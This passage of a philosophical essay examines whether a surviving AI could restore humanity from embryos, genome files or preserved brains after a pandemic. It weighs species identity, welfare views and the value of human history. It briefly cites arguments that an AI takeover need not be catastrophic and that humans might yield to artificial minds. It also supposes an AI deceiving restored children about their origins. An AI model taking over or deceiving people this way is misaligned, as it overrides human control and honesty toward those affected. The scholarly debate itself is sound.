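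| Humans designed afresh from pictures | An idea of what humans looked like |

Svetlana Yashina's team found the campion fruits in ancient ground-squirrel burrows. The ripe seeds failed to grow, so the team cultured tissue from unripe fruits and raised plants from that. Every cell in the new plants still came from the division of an earlier campion cell. Slater and Clatterbuck imagine that this tissue had been all that was left of the species, and treat its revival as a case of a species persisting through a long gap. They say much the same of potatoes regrown from stored seed a thousand years after a disease wiped them out. A thawed human embryo has, if anything, a better claim than the campion tissue to continue its species, because it is already a whole organism.

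None of these philosophers ranks the six cases, but their arguments suggest where each would stop accepting them. Hull should accept the campion and the embryo, because the chain of living cells never broke. The nucleus is harder for him, because he judges a merger of two organisms by how much material each contributes and how far the change disrupts their organization, and here nearly all the DNA is human but most of the cell is not. He would reject the file, since a person built from it is much like the scientist's creature in his example. Ghiselin would probably stop at the same point, because he holds that a species that has ended is gone forever. On Delord's second reading, even the nucleus would not qualify, since the new egg may belong to another species' stream of life.

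Piotrowska could accept the nucleus and any DNA copied directly from human remains, but probably not the sequence file. Slater and Clatterbuck suggest that a series of linked copying events might be enough. That series could include sequencing Ana's DNA, storing the result and later building DNA to match. They become less sure as guesswork replaces copying, and they would exclude humans designed from pictures. Crane doesn't say where the limit is. She argues only that Hull hasn't shown continuity to be necessary, and her remarks about dodos that evolve repeatedly leave open whether a species needs any causal link.

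Slater and Clatterbuck compare asking how much guesswork is too much to the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap. There may be no exact limit, but it matters where the guesses come from. Suppose 1% of one of Ana's chromosome sets is missing, or about 30 million letters. If the AI fills the gap from another woman's genome, about 30,000 letters will probably differ from Ana's, but they will all come from a human being, and the child will have a second genetic mother. If the AI uses a chimpanzee's genome, about 350,000 letters will differ from Ana's, and the whole stretch will come from an ape. If it uses a model trained on thousands of human genomes, the result will still depend on those people, though nobody will be able to tell which of them supplied a particular letter.

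A restorer that had only pictures, such as the drawings of a man and a woman on the Pioneer plaques, could make creatures that looked like us but had completely different cells. Even if it produced a real human genome by a very unlikely coincidence, the case would only be like Hull's example of the turkeys and the dodo.

Hull's reason for wanting continuity suggests where to draw the line. Selection makes some variants more common and others rarer, and these changes can build up only if each generation inherits from the last. The sickle-cell variant, for example, became common in parts of Africa because one copy of it protects against malaria. Suppose 10% of the gene copies in a population had a variant like this, and the vault held the genomes of 2,500 people chosen at random. The variant's frequency in the vault would typically be within about half a percentage point of 10%. If the AI used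 all the genomes equally, the first generation it created would start with almost the same mix of variants that selection had left, and evolution could continue from there.

A large set of genome files can therefore pass on the inherited variation that evolution needs, which was Hull's reason for thinking species needed unbroken reproduction. A single genome would lose most of that variation, and a picture couldn't pass on any. Hull could still insist that the files are only a very good description of the old lineage and that the AI's children would begin a new one, but he could no longer argue that evolution requires this. He would simply be preferring one kind of copying over another, and the case for counting the AI's children as part of the old lineage seems at least as strong as his.

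### Embryos in a freezer and files in a vault

If viable embryos survived the pandemic, the species may never have ended, just as a plant species can last through a winter as seeds. In a passage that Piotrowska quotes, Alastair Gunn imagines a species that survives each winter only as unfertilized eggs and sperm, and relies on other organisms to bring them together. Not even an embryo exists during the winter, but we wouldn't say that a new species evolved every spring.

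The view that species are individuals supports this conclusion surprisingly well. Crane points out that if a species is an individual, its parts include parts of organisms as well as whole organisms, and nothing in the idea of an individual gives whole organisms a special status. A frozen human egg could therefore be a surviving part of *Homo sapiens* even if an embryo isn't yet a human being. This rule needs some limit, since otherwise preserved baby teeth would be enough for the species to survive. A reasonable limit is that the part must still be able to play its role in reproduction.

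Clinics in the United States alone probably hold more than a million frozen embryos. On this view, the human species would survive the death of the last patient in the pandemic. It would go extinct only when the liquid nitrogen around the embryos boiled away or, if the AI kept the tanks full, when radiation had killed the last embryo.

An embryo also needs a womb. If neither an animal nor a machine could carry the embryos, it would be fairer to call the species doomed than dormant. Conservation biologists make a similar distinction when they call a species functionally extinct because its last members can no longer reproduce. The last bucardo was still alive in 1999, but she had no mate and couldn't reproduce without help.

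An embryo bank could prevent a species' extinction, but a genome file could at best help to reverse it. An embryo can develop if something gives it the right surroundings, whereas someone would have to build an organism from the file. Copying or deleting the file doesn't create or kill anyone. Geneticists have published genomes of Neanderthals and woolly mammoths, and people still consider both extinct.

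If the AI had both embryos and genome files, Hull's rule would give the embryos added importance. The people who grew from them would be human by anyone's standard. Someone built from a file could then join the species by having children with one of them, just as the scientist's creature could in Hull's example. A single surviving embryo might be enough to let thousands of people built from files join the species.

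The order would matter, though. Suppose the AI thawed the embryo only after there was already a town of a million people built from files. If people in the town paired off at random, then within about a thousand years the woman who grew from the embryo would be an ancestor of either everyone there or no one. Even if everyone descended from her, almost none of their DNA would be hers. Hull says that the extent of the mixing matters when two species mix, so he might well conclude that she had joined their species instead of bringing them into ours. To satisfy Hull, the AI should raise the embryos first and then let the people built from files marry into their families.

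## How much lost welfare restoration could make good

Even if everyone in the AI's towns is *Homo sapiens*, the eight billion people who died in the pandemic are still dead, and nobody was born for most of the next ten thousand years. How much of that loss the towns make up for depends largely on whether one person's good life can make up for the loss of another's.

### The people who died

The girl with Ana's genome has none of Ana's memories, and any happiness she has is her own, not Ana's. At the 2017 debate where Gregory Kaebnick warned about the zoo, George Church said he would love to be brought back, but "there's the bit about the memories", according to Nautilus.

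The pandemic made Ana suffer and then took away the years she had left. No restorer can change her suffering, but one might be able to give back the years if her brain was preserved. Brain preservation means fixing the structure of a brain around the time of death, with chemicals, cold or both, in the hope that someone can later revive the person or copy the brain into a computer. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest sending frozen brains or whole bodies to the Moon, and think it would be ethical to reconstruct anyone who had asked for it.

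Ten thousand years of background radiation would probably not erase the information in a frozen brain. The total dose would be about 10 gray, and doctors often give cancer patients 30 gray to the whole brain, after which the patients still know who they are. The dose would kill frozen cells, but a restorer might need only to read how the cells were connected.

That assumes the brain's structure stores memories without any continuing activity. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, point out that surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their long-term memories and personality largely intact. In one experiment, *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, kept a learned behaviour through freezing and revival. But *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has independently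 replicated that experiment, which one of the paper's own authors carried out. The worm also has about 300 nerve cells, compared with our 86 billion, and nobody has yet revived a preserved human.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists conducted between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 came from a list of experts on how the brain stores memories, and the rest had submitted work to a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents estimated how likely it was that a laboratory animal's brain, if successfully preserved with chemicals and cold, "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave a figure near the median.

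Bringing someone back would take much more than decoding a few memories. The survey's respondents also estimated how likely it was that a preserved brain, together with general knowledge of the species, could in theory be enough to build a digital copy with the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40%, rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded the animal's brain cells while it was alive.

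Only 12% of the memory experts and 7% of the conference group responded. One of the researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports brain preservation, and another has written a book arguing that we should abolish death. But the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't especially attract preservation enthusiasts.

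Doctors were less hopeful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025, 150 of them in primary care. The survey described an elderly patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with tests showing that the brain was intact down to the connections between cells. The doctors gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality remained for revival to be possible, even in the distant future. Asked more generally about revival after preservation, 27.9% found it plausible and 47.0% implausible.

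Both surveys assumed nearly ideal preservation, which would be very hard to provide in a pandemic that was also killing the preservation teams. Only several hundred people have been preserved so far. They died before the pandemic, so reviving them would not bring back any of its victims. Even if the teams preserved a million victims, more than 99.9% of the dead could not be revived.

Some doctors also doubted that a revived patient would be the same person. If the AI can read Ana's brain and build a woman who remembers her life, it can build two of them. They can't both be Ana, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be her. Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in such cases, and that having someone continue your memories and character is about as good as surviving. Anyone who disagrees will say that Ana's years are still lost. Repairing her original brain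 would be less open to this objection, because the AI could do it only once.

### The total view

On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, summed over everyone who ever lives. New people can therefore make up for lost ones. If *D* is the loss to those who die, *V* the value of the future that extinction cuts off, *p* the chance of restoration and *f* the share of *V* that a restoration would recover, the expected loss is roughly

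*D* + *V*(1 − *pf*).

A genome archive can reduce only the second part. If restoration were certain and complete, *p* and *f* would both be 1 and only *D* would remain.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) conservatively estimates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least 10^16 more lives of normal length. The eight billion people alive now might lose half a lifetime each on average, or four billion lifetimes in all, which is less than a millionth of *V*. So on the total view, if the AI recovered a millionth of *V*, that would more than make up for the death of everyone alive. Many people would take this as an objection to the total view.

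Not everyone who adds up welfare agrees that *V* is positive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that views which give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to count early extinction as bad. Others think that humans harm animals so much that the world would be better off without us. If they are right, restoring humans makes things worse. Restoration also makes things worse on any ordinary version of the total view if the new people's lives are bad enough to make *f* negative.

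### A worked case with invented figures

Suppose no AI survives, so the record has to last 100 million years, until a new species appears. Turchin and Denkenberger list what would have to go right. The chances below are invented to show how the calculation works, and each is the chance of that step if everything above it has already happened.

| Condition | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe spares other complex life, and nothing as bad follows | 60% |
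| A new civilization arises on Earth, or aliens visit | 25% |
| The record lasts until then | 50% |
| The new civilization or the visitors find it | 40% |
| They are able and willing to recreate humans | 20% |

Multiplying these gives

*p* = 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.006.

The share recovered depends partly on the delay. Turchin and Denkenberger cite an estimate that Earth's climate will suit humans for another 1.3 billion years. Waiting 100 million years uses up about 8% of that, leaving 92%. They also warn that the finder might recreate only a small fraction of today's population, for an uncertain length of time. If it gave humans room for a tenth of the people who would otherwise have lived, *f* would be 0.92 × 0.1, or 0.092. Then

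*pf* = 0.006 × 0.092 ≈ 0.00055,

and the expected loss would be *D* + 0.99945*V*.

If *V* is Bostrom's 10^16 lives, this small chance of restoration is worth about 5.5 trillion lives, more than 600 times the number of people alive today, but it reduces the loss of the future by only about 0.055 per cent.

A different restorer could change the result far more than small adjustments to these figures. If an AI outlived us and knew about the vault, the first four conditions might be almost certain, and *p* would depend mainly on whether the AI was able and willing to act. A wait of ten thousand years would use up less than 0.001 per cent of the 1.3 billion years. Once the towns exist, *p* no longer matters and the loss is *D* + *V*(1 − *f*).

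### What a delay costs

The 8% figure applies if humans would have lasted as long as the climate allowed. Suppose instead that humanity had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out each century, another invented figure. It would then last about 100,000 years on average. Restored humans facing the same risk would last about as long on average, even if they began 100 million years late, so the delay itself would cause almost no loss of welfare.

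The loss would also be less than 8% if humans had been going to settle other galaxies. Bostrom puts the furthest they could reach at 4.74 gigaparsecs, or about 15.5 billion light years. Because the universe is expanding ever faster, that limit shrinks by about one light year per year. In 100 million years it would shrink by about 0.6%, and the number of galaxies within reach would fall by about 2%.

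How the restorer treats the new people could matter far more. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life. A reserve of a million happy people on Earth would provide only 10^15 years, even if it lasted a billion years. Its *f* would be practically zero relative to that larger future. An AI that cared about total welfare would therefore have to let the population grow, and probably let people leave Earth, to make up for much of the loss.

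### If the finder is already doing well

Turchin and Denkenberger concede that restoring humans may add little value, because the civilization that restored them could itself colonize the galaxy. The total view counts all welfare, human or not, so if intelligent lizards found the vault, their own happy lives would already have replaced some of the value lost to human extinction.

In the worked case, there is a 15% chance that a new civilization arises or visits (0.6 × 0.25). If it is as valuable as ours would have been over the remaining 92% of the time, its expected value is 0.138*V*, which is 250 times the expected value of the restoration. Even that may overstate the value of restoring humans, because they would use land and energy that the lizards could use. If both species got the same welfare from the same resources, restoring humans would add no welfare.

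Turchin and Denkenberger make an exception for a message that helps the finder avoid its own extinction. In the worked case, the chance that a finder exists and reads the message is 3% (0.15 × 0.5 × 0.4). If its warnings cut the finder's risk of dying out by two percentage points, they would be worth

0.03 × 0.02 × 0.92*V* ≈ 0.00055*V*,

the same as the restoration. The finder would not have to recreate anyone for the message to do this good.

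An AI that feels nothing is a different case, because its existence adds no welfare. Greaves notes that a takeover by such an AI need not be a catastrophe if it goes on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Restored humans could be those beings. But if the AI could make other creatures that were happier or needed fewer resources, then on the total view, it should make those creatures instead.

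The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, takes this reasoning further and argues that if artificial minds would have much better lives than ours, we should bring about our own extinction to free resources for them. Finneron-Burns thinks that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. She suggests that being human may matter to us because we feel kinship with other humans, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the universe. Someone who agrees with her has a reason, which the total view can't provide, to want humans in particular back.

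### The person-affecting view

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. In its simplest form, this view removes *V* from the calculation and leaves only *D*. Creating children from genomes does nothing to reduce *D*, because creating a new person doesn't compensate someone who has died.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, attribute a related argument to Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick. Both deny that stopping possible people with good lives from being born makes it wrong to cause extinction. Their argument is about what makes an act wrong, while the person-affecting view is about what makes an outcome worse. But if they are right, the people who would have been born during the ten thousand years have no complaint, and the AI didn't owe its children existence.

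Finneron-Burns acknowledges that other philosophers disagree. Some think that a person benefits from being brought into existence with a good life. Others think that a good life makes the world better even if it doesn't benefit that person. Either view would put *V* back into the calculation.

Beard and Kaczmarek question the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to exist. If they do have one, extinction may wrong the people it prevents from being born. But the AI's children would be different people, and giving them lives wouldn't satisfy the claims of those who were never born. The total view avoids this problem because it adds up welfare regardless of whose it is.

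Many people with person-affecting views hold that the prospect of a happy life is no reason to create someone, but the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to. An AI that held this view would count the risk of suffering among the first children against restoration, but wouldn't count their possible happiness in its favor. It might restore humans only if doing so would benefit someone who already existed, perhaps the AI itself. Once the children were born, though, their welfare would count as much as anyone's.

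The two views also have different implications for what to store. If *V* matters most, a thousand genomes that could found a population are worth far more than one frozen brain. On a person-affecting view, the brain is worth more, provided that reviving it would bring back someone who had died. Even if nobody ever used them, genome files could still help people who exist anyway, because some of the dying might find comfort in the thought that humans would return.

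### Is a reversed extinction an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. If the threat comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe. His earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguishes "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or cope with, from "terminal" ones, which annihilate or irreversibly cripple them.

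If the AI's towns grow into a civilization that can do everything ours could have done, the extinction will have interrupted that potential but not permanently destroyed it. The extinction might therefore not count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom also writes in his later paper that existential risks affect all, or almost all, future generations. A gap of ten thousand years removes about 400 generations out of the 40 million that might live in a billion years.

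Under Bostrom's definition, a temporary extinction could still be an existential catastrophe if a species counts as extinct whenever it has no living members, because "permanent" applies only to the loss of potential. He counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe even though another intelligent species might evolve after us, stressing that such a species might never appear or might lack the qualities we value. But he allows that some extinctions could be "relatively benign", and one that a restorer fully reversed might be among them.

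The AI in the running case might itself count as "humanity" in Bostrom's sense. Like Ord's, his definition isn't limited to *Homo sapiens* and includes any life from Earth that can develop language, science, technology and a culture that builds on itself. If the AI qualifies, the pandemic could be an existential catastrophe only through a loss of potential. A poor restoration might not prevent that loss. If the AI kept people in a reserve forever and did nothing more with its own abilities, Bostrom could call the result permanent stagnation, which is also an existential catastrophe.

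Greaves considers two definitions based on how much value an event destroys. Under the first, the event must actually destroy a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, and under the second, it must destroy a large fraction of the expected value. She suggests that "a large fraction" could reasonably mean 50% or 90%.

Her definitions need adjusting for reversible extinction. She measures the value of humanity's future by how much would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct immediately. If a restorer would later bring humans back, less would be lost, yet any extinction would still destroy all of the future's value by definition. It would be fairer to compare humanity's future with an extinction that nobody ever reverses and that no other civilization follows.

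By that comparison, a restoration that recovered 92% of *V* would keep the actual loss far below either threshold. In the worked case, however, the catastrophe destroys more than 99.9% of the expected value if we count only human lives, and about 86% if we also count the chance of another flourishing civilization. The second figure passes the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. Expected loss is the better guide for people deciding how hard to fight a pandemic, since they can't know whether anyone will open the vault, while actual loss is the better guide for judging the AI's work afterwards.

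### Would a backup make people careless?

Insurers use the term "moral hazard" when people take more risks because they are insured. Britt Wray reports in Nautilus that most of the many conservation biologists she interviewed had a similar worry about de-extinction, that the public may do less to save a species now if it thinks scientists can bring it back later. Claudio Campagna and colleagues argued in 2017 that the language of de-extinction makes extinction seem reversible and so less serious. Wray asks whether the prospect of an AI recreating humans would make people more or less complacent about their own survival. The interviews and Campagna's argument make the danger plausible, but they don't measure any change in behaviour.

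The worry that people will let a species die out because its DNA is stored seems weaker for humans than for other animals. Unlike someone who lets a frog species die out, someone who lets humanity die out will probably die too, along with their family. A genome archive does not compensate them for that, whereas ordinary insurance usually pays the policyholder.

People who care about the distant future for its own sake might be more tempted to relax, since they could see a backup as protecting what they value most. They are also some of the people most likely to work on preventing extinction. For them, the worked case is a warning. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, another invented figure. The record then recovers

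0.1 × 0.00055*V* = 0.000055*V*

in expectation. If relying on it raised the risk of extinction from 10% to just 10.01%, it would do more harm than good.

The better the backup, the more complacency it could cause and still be worth having. If an AI had a 20% chance of restoring almost all of *V*, the archive would be worth having unless it raised the risk of extinction by more than about two percentage points. But a backup that good would also give people more reason to be complacent.

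Archives could also take money and attention from prevention. Turchin and Denkenberger say they want a cheap project for this reason, and they don't claim it would reduce existential risk more cost-effectively than other work. Sending a disc on a lander already going to the Moon probably takes little away from pandemic research, but a billion-dollar lander with a drill might take more.

Brain preservation could make people more careful about developing powerful AI. One argument for developing it quickly is that it might cure diseases that are killing people now. If doctors could reliably preserve the brains of dying patients, those patients would lose less by waiting, so there would be less reason to rush. A genome archive would not have this effect, because it would not benefit the patients themselves.

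## Whether the value of human history could be restored

Some philosophers think human extinction would be bad for reasons other than its effect on total welfare. Humanity may be valuable in itself. Much of what people do now may matter to them only because others will live after them. Earlier generations made sacrifices for posterity, and humans have begun long projects, such as science, that they haven't finished. The philosophers who developed these ideas were writing about humans who survive or die out, not humans who come back, so applying their arguments to the AI's towns requires inference. If they are right about why human survival matters, would the towns have the same value?

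### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons to want humanity to last. One is that it would maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has "final value", which means that it is valuable for its own sake. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Frick says humanity is special because humans reason, use complex language, respond to moral reasons, make and enjoy art and science, and have a sense of history.

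Frick thinks that valuing humanity gives us a reason to keep it going, but not to have more people alive at once, just as someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza wants it to last but doesn't need a second one. By this standard, a small restoration could do much better than it does on the total view. On the total view, a reserve of a million happy people would recover almost none of the value of a future in which humans filled other galaxies, but a million people are enough for languages, orchestras and universities. Frick also thinks that humanity should survive in a flourishing state, so a zoo would not be enough, however long it lasted.

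Finneron-Burns points out that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die and need replacing, so humanity is more like a forest. If vandals destroyed the Sphinx and sculptors carved an exact copy, the Sphinx would still be gone. If a fire killed every tree in a forest and rangers replanted it with seeds collected there before the fire, people might argue about whether it was the same forest, but few would say that everything valuable about the old one had gone. If humanity is like the forest, the towns could have the value Frick describes, though the world would have lacked it for ten thousand years.

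The children would probably need the library too, because a sense of history is one of the things Frick values. They would certainly gain one, but it would be very odd, because they would learn from the library about billions of people who had all died, and from the AI that they themselves had been made by a machine.

### Forged landscapes and copied birds

In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot argued that a mining company cannot fully make up for destroying a landscape by restoring it. He compared restored landscapes to forged works of art. Even if nobody could tell the difference, people value wild places partly because natural forces made them over a very long time, and a restored one would be the work of planners and machines.

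Douglas Campbell (2017), in *On the Authenticity of De-Extinct Organisms, and the Genesis Argument*, asks whether the same complaint applies to recreated species. The environmental ethicist Ben Minteer had suggested that it does, because engineered animals won't have evolved alongside other species over millennia. Campbell calls this the "genesis argument" and sets it out in steps:

1. An organism's history, especially its ancient evolutionary origin, is a substantial part of its value to people.
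2. De-extinction doesn't carry that history over to the new organisms.
3. Organisms that lack a substantial part of what made the originals valuable are not authentic members of the same species.
4. So recreated organisms are not authentic members of the extinct species.

Campbell rejects the second step. Suppose he admires a canyon and hopes that his grandchildren will see it. If a mine destroys the canyon and engineers build a copy, his grandchildren won't see what he wanted them to see. But suppose he hears a kokako, a New Zealand songbird, and hopes that his grandchildren will hear one too. He doesn't expect them to hear the same bird, which will have died by then. Living things reproduce and die, so a species lasts only because each generation copies its genes and traits into the next. Campbell compares a species to a relay team whose runners drop out after passing on the baton.

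Campbell then imagines a huia, an extinct relative of the kokako, that a collector shot and a museum kept. She had inherited an ancient design from her mother, because her mother's genes and traits were copied into her. If biologists build a new bird from her genome, it gets the same design in the same way. His principle is that if *A* has a design created by *X*, and *B* is an accurate copy of *A*, then *B* has *X*'s design too. Builders who copy a house exactly are still following the architect's design, even if they never met the architect. Likewise, biologists who copied the huia would be following a design that evolution created.

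This seems right about human bodies. A girl with Ana's genome would have hands and a voice box shaped by the same millions of years of evolution as Ana's. If the AI had edited her genome to keep out viruses, it would have designed only that part.

Elliot's complaint about human interference also makes little sense when applied to people. Signs of planning may spoil a wilderness, but human history consists largely of people planning things, and some of their plans have affected our genes. For example, many adults can digest milk because their ancestors kept cattle. Any complaint about the origin of the AI's children would therefore have to be that the planner wasn't human, not simply that someone planned it.

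### Knowing where you came from

Campbell's reply is weaker for the rest of human history, because his principle covers only designs. He accepts that a copied house was built at a different time and by different people than the original. Those differences hardly matter for the huia, since no huia cares who her ancestors were or how they lived.

Many adopted people look for their birth parents even after a happy childhood, and they want to know about particular people and what happened to them. The AI's children might feel the same about the people whose genomes they have. If those genomes came from the 1000 Genomes Project, the children could learn very little, because the volunteers are anonymous. A boy might learn that his donor was a Yoruba man from Ibadan in Nigeria, but not the man's name or whether he was kind.

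Families pass on their history by telling it, and the people who tell it usually knew some of those involved. Even a full biography would not replace this. The AI could play the girl a recording of Ana singing a song, but nobody who had known Ana could tell her that Ana always sang it too fast.

None of this has to make the children forgeries, because a forgery misleads people about where it came from. German forces destroyed most of Warsaw's Old Town during the Second World War. Poles rebuilt it, guided partly by eighteenth-century paintings, and in 1980 UNESCO added it to the World Heritage List as a reconstruction. Visitors who know this have no reason to feel cheated, and the rebuilding is now part of what they admire. The AI's towns could be like Warsaw if the AI told the children about the pandemic, the long gap and the vault. If it gave them invented grandparents and fake old churches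 to make them believe humans had never died out, Elliot's comparison would fit much better.

The comparison with Warsaw is limited, though, because many of those who rebuilt the city had lived in it and were restoring something of their own. The AI would be rebuilding someone else's past for children who had not asked for it.

Lean argues instead that a revived population can be worth making even if it doesn't belong to the lost species. He says de-extinction technologies are united by their use of the remains of extinct populations, not by an aim to recreate species. He denies that conservation needs authenticity, because people and cultures differ in how much they value it, and in many cases a new kind of organism would be just as desirable. He is also unconvinced that we owe extinct populations a debt that only the return of the same species could satisfy.

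Lean's argument, applied to humans, suggests that the AI could have good reasons to make people even if they were only replicas. They might live well, write good music and be glad to exist, and their novelty might be interesting in itself. But Lean is asking whether revived populations are worth having, and a new population could be worth having without restoring anything. Someone who wants human history in particular to continue needs some connection between the new people and the old ones.

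### What the last generation could hope for

Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean other people living on after you. In *The Afterlife*, he asks how you would react if you knew you would live a normal lifespan but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed and would lose interest in many of the things they now do.

Part of the dismay would be about friends and family dying early, so Scheffler also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but most people lose interest even in food, music and sex. He finds this broadly plausible but admits he is speculating. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

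If the people in the novel learned that a reliable AI would start making children again in ten thousand years, the news might help some of them more than others. Cancer researchers would still have future patients, but an AI that could build healthy babies would probably know more about cancer than they did. Novelists might be happier, because they could still write for future readers. Margaret Atwood has already done this over a much shorter span. She wrote a book for the Future Library in Norway, which won't publish it until 2114.

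People who devote themselves to a tradition would be harder to console. Scheffler describes them as custodians of values that they received from others and will pass on. A rabbi or a violin teacher in the last generation could record everything she knew, but she would have no pupil, so the AI would have to be the next custodian.

Recreating humans would do least to restore personal ties. Scheffler suggests that people find it comforting to die before some of their friends, because the future then seems like a party they had to leave early. If humans were recreated after ten thousand years, none of them would remember the people who had died.

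All of this comfort depends on what people believe, whatever the AI eventually does. In the running case, nobody had told the AI to restore humans, so the people dying in the pandemic had little reason to expect it, and the towns couldn't make their last months less bleak. A promise of restoration would have comforted them just as much if it were never kept.

But Scheffler also thinks that the future matters to us in its own right, and that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. A restoration could fulfil that wish even for people who died in despair. If a woman drowns in a shipwreck hoping that her children will reach the shore, and they do, her hope is fulfilled even though she never knows it.

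The gap may still be a problem. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that our existing attachments give us reasons to want the "chain of human generations" to continue indefinitely. The pandemic breaks that chain in the ordinary sense. In a blog post about Scheffler's ideas, Lawrence Crocker (2021) makes one of the few direct remarks about recreated humans. He thinks one reason to care about future generations is a love of humanity that comes from belonging to it. He imagines people cloned from Egyptian mummies, or even from the early human bones found at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, and sees no reason why they shouldn't benefit from that love too.

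Crocker seems right that a gap of thousands of years wouldn't make such people unlovable. But if they appeared today, eight billion people could welcome them, whereas no humans would be alive to welcome the AI's children. Any human love for those children would have to come in advance, from the people who filled the vault.

Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the human species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. If he is right, most of the reasons to avoid extinction in the running case disappeared when the pandemic's victims died. The AI would have those reasons only if it shared some of the victims' attachments. The restored humans would soon have attachments and projects of their own, but humanity wouldn't last forever the second time either, so by bringing it back the AI would ensure that there was one day another last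 generation.

### Debts to the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that it would be wrong for humanity to bring about its own extinction even if everyone alive agreed to it. They say extinction would wrong the people who had sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

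If the pandemic was a natural accident that nobody could have prevented, nobody wronged the dead by causing it. Extinction could still have made their sacrifices less worthwhile, and a restoration might reverse some of that. During the siege of Leningrad, several botanists starved to death while protecting a collection of seeds and tubers they could have eaten. If the AI had kept those crop varieties and its towns grew them, the botanists' sacrifice would again help feed people. It would be harder to do the same for a soldier who died defending his country, because the country no longer exists, and giving some of the children its flag and anthem wouldn't restore what he died for.

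In a reply, *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) objects that it isn't clear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. Suppose a mother went hungry so that her daughter could go to school, and the daughter had a long and happy life. If the benefit was the daughter's life, extinction centuries later didn't diminish it, and the AI has nothing to repair. If the benefit has to keep reaching new generations, the children the AI creates can receive it only through whatever the daughter left in the surviving records.

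Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument relies on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of coming into existence. Without it, the AI can't make past sacrifices more worthwhile just by creating people, though it could still do so by teaching them things that others had suffered to discover.

An AI descended from our machines has benefited from past sacrifices too, since people died building the mines, railways and power stations that made those machines possible. If accepting the benefits of a sacrifice brings a duty to make good use of them, the AI might have that duty. That would give it a reason to open the vault even if it didn't particularly like humans. It might reply that it is itself posterity and can fulfil the duty by doing something worthwhile with its own existence. Few people who made sacrifices for posterity were thinking of either a machine or children grown from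 anonymous genomes.

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) doubts that duties to the dead explain why extinction would be bad. He thinks there is a better reason to look at what earlier generations began.

### Finishing what others started

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours aren't complete. Knutzen develops this thought by distinguishing perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal. Science has such a goal, the systematic understanding of nature. He assumes that art doesn't, so people can continue it but can't complete it.

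He therefore contrasts his view with Scheffler's, which emphasizes preserving what people already care about. A civilization that kept all our customs but never learned anything new would preserve a great deal without making any progress.

Progress-value is also different from welfare. Knutzen thinks that even if scientific progress did nothing to make future people better off, it would still be meaningful if they found a unified theory of physical forces or learned how common intelligent life is. He compares progress to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners never see the finish, but they share in the team's success, and it doesn't matter who runs the last stretch.

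By this standard, the AI's towns could do very well. If the children learn physics from the library and then go beyond it, they continue a human project from where it stopped. The delay itself takes away little of the value, which depends on getting closer to the goal rather than on how many years people spend on it.

But the recreated children would have to share the goals of the people whose work they continued. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and stopped in the sixteenth century, leaving it unfinished. Others resumed work in 1842, using a medieval drawing of the façade that had been rediscovered a few decades earlier, and finished in 1880. They didn't need to show that they descended from the original masons, because they knew what the masons had wanted to build and chose to build it. Unlike science after human extinction, however, the cathedral had people living around it throughout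 the interruption, and they used it as a church for most of that time.

People already join science by choice, and a student doesn't have to be related to Newton to continue his work. If restored humans understood what earlier scientists were trying to find out and decided to keep looking, it would be hard to deny that they had inherited the project, whatever one thinks about their biological descent. They could inherit a religion or a political cause by choice too, though some communities also require an unbroken line of teachers or priests.

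The recreated people must be free to choose whether to continue their predecessors' projects. An AI that trained every child to be a physicist would be pursuing its own project with human workers. If it leaves them free, they may prefer to fish, and then science stays unfinished. A restorer can therefore offer people their predecessors' projects but can't guarantee that anyone will take them up.

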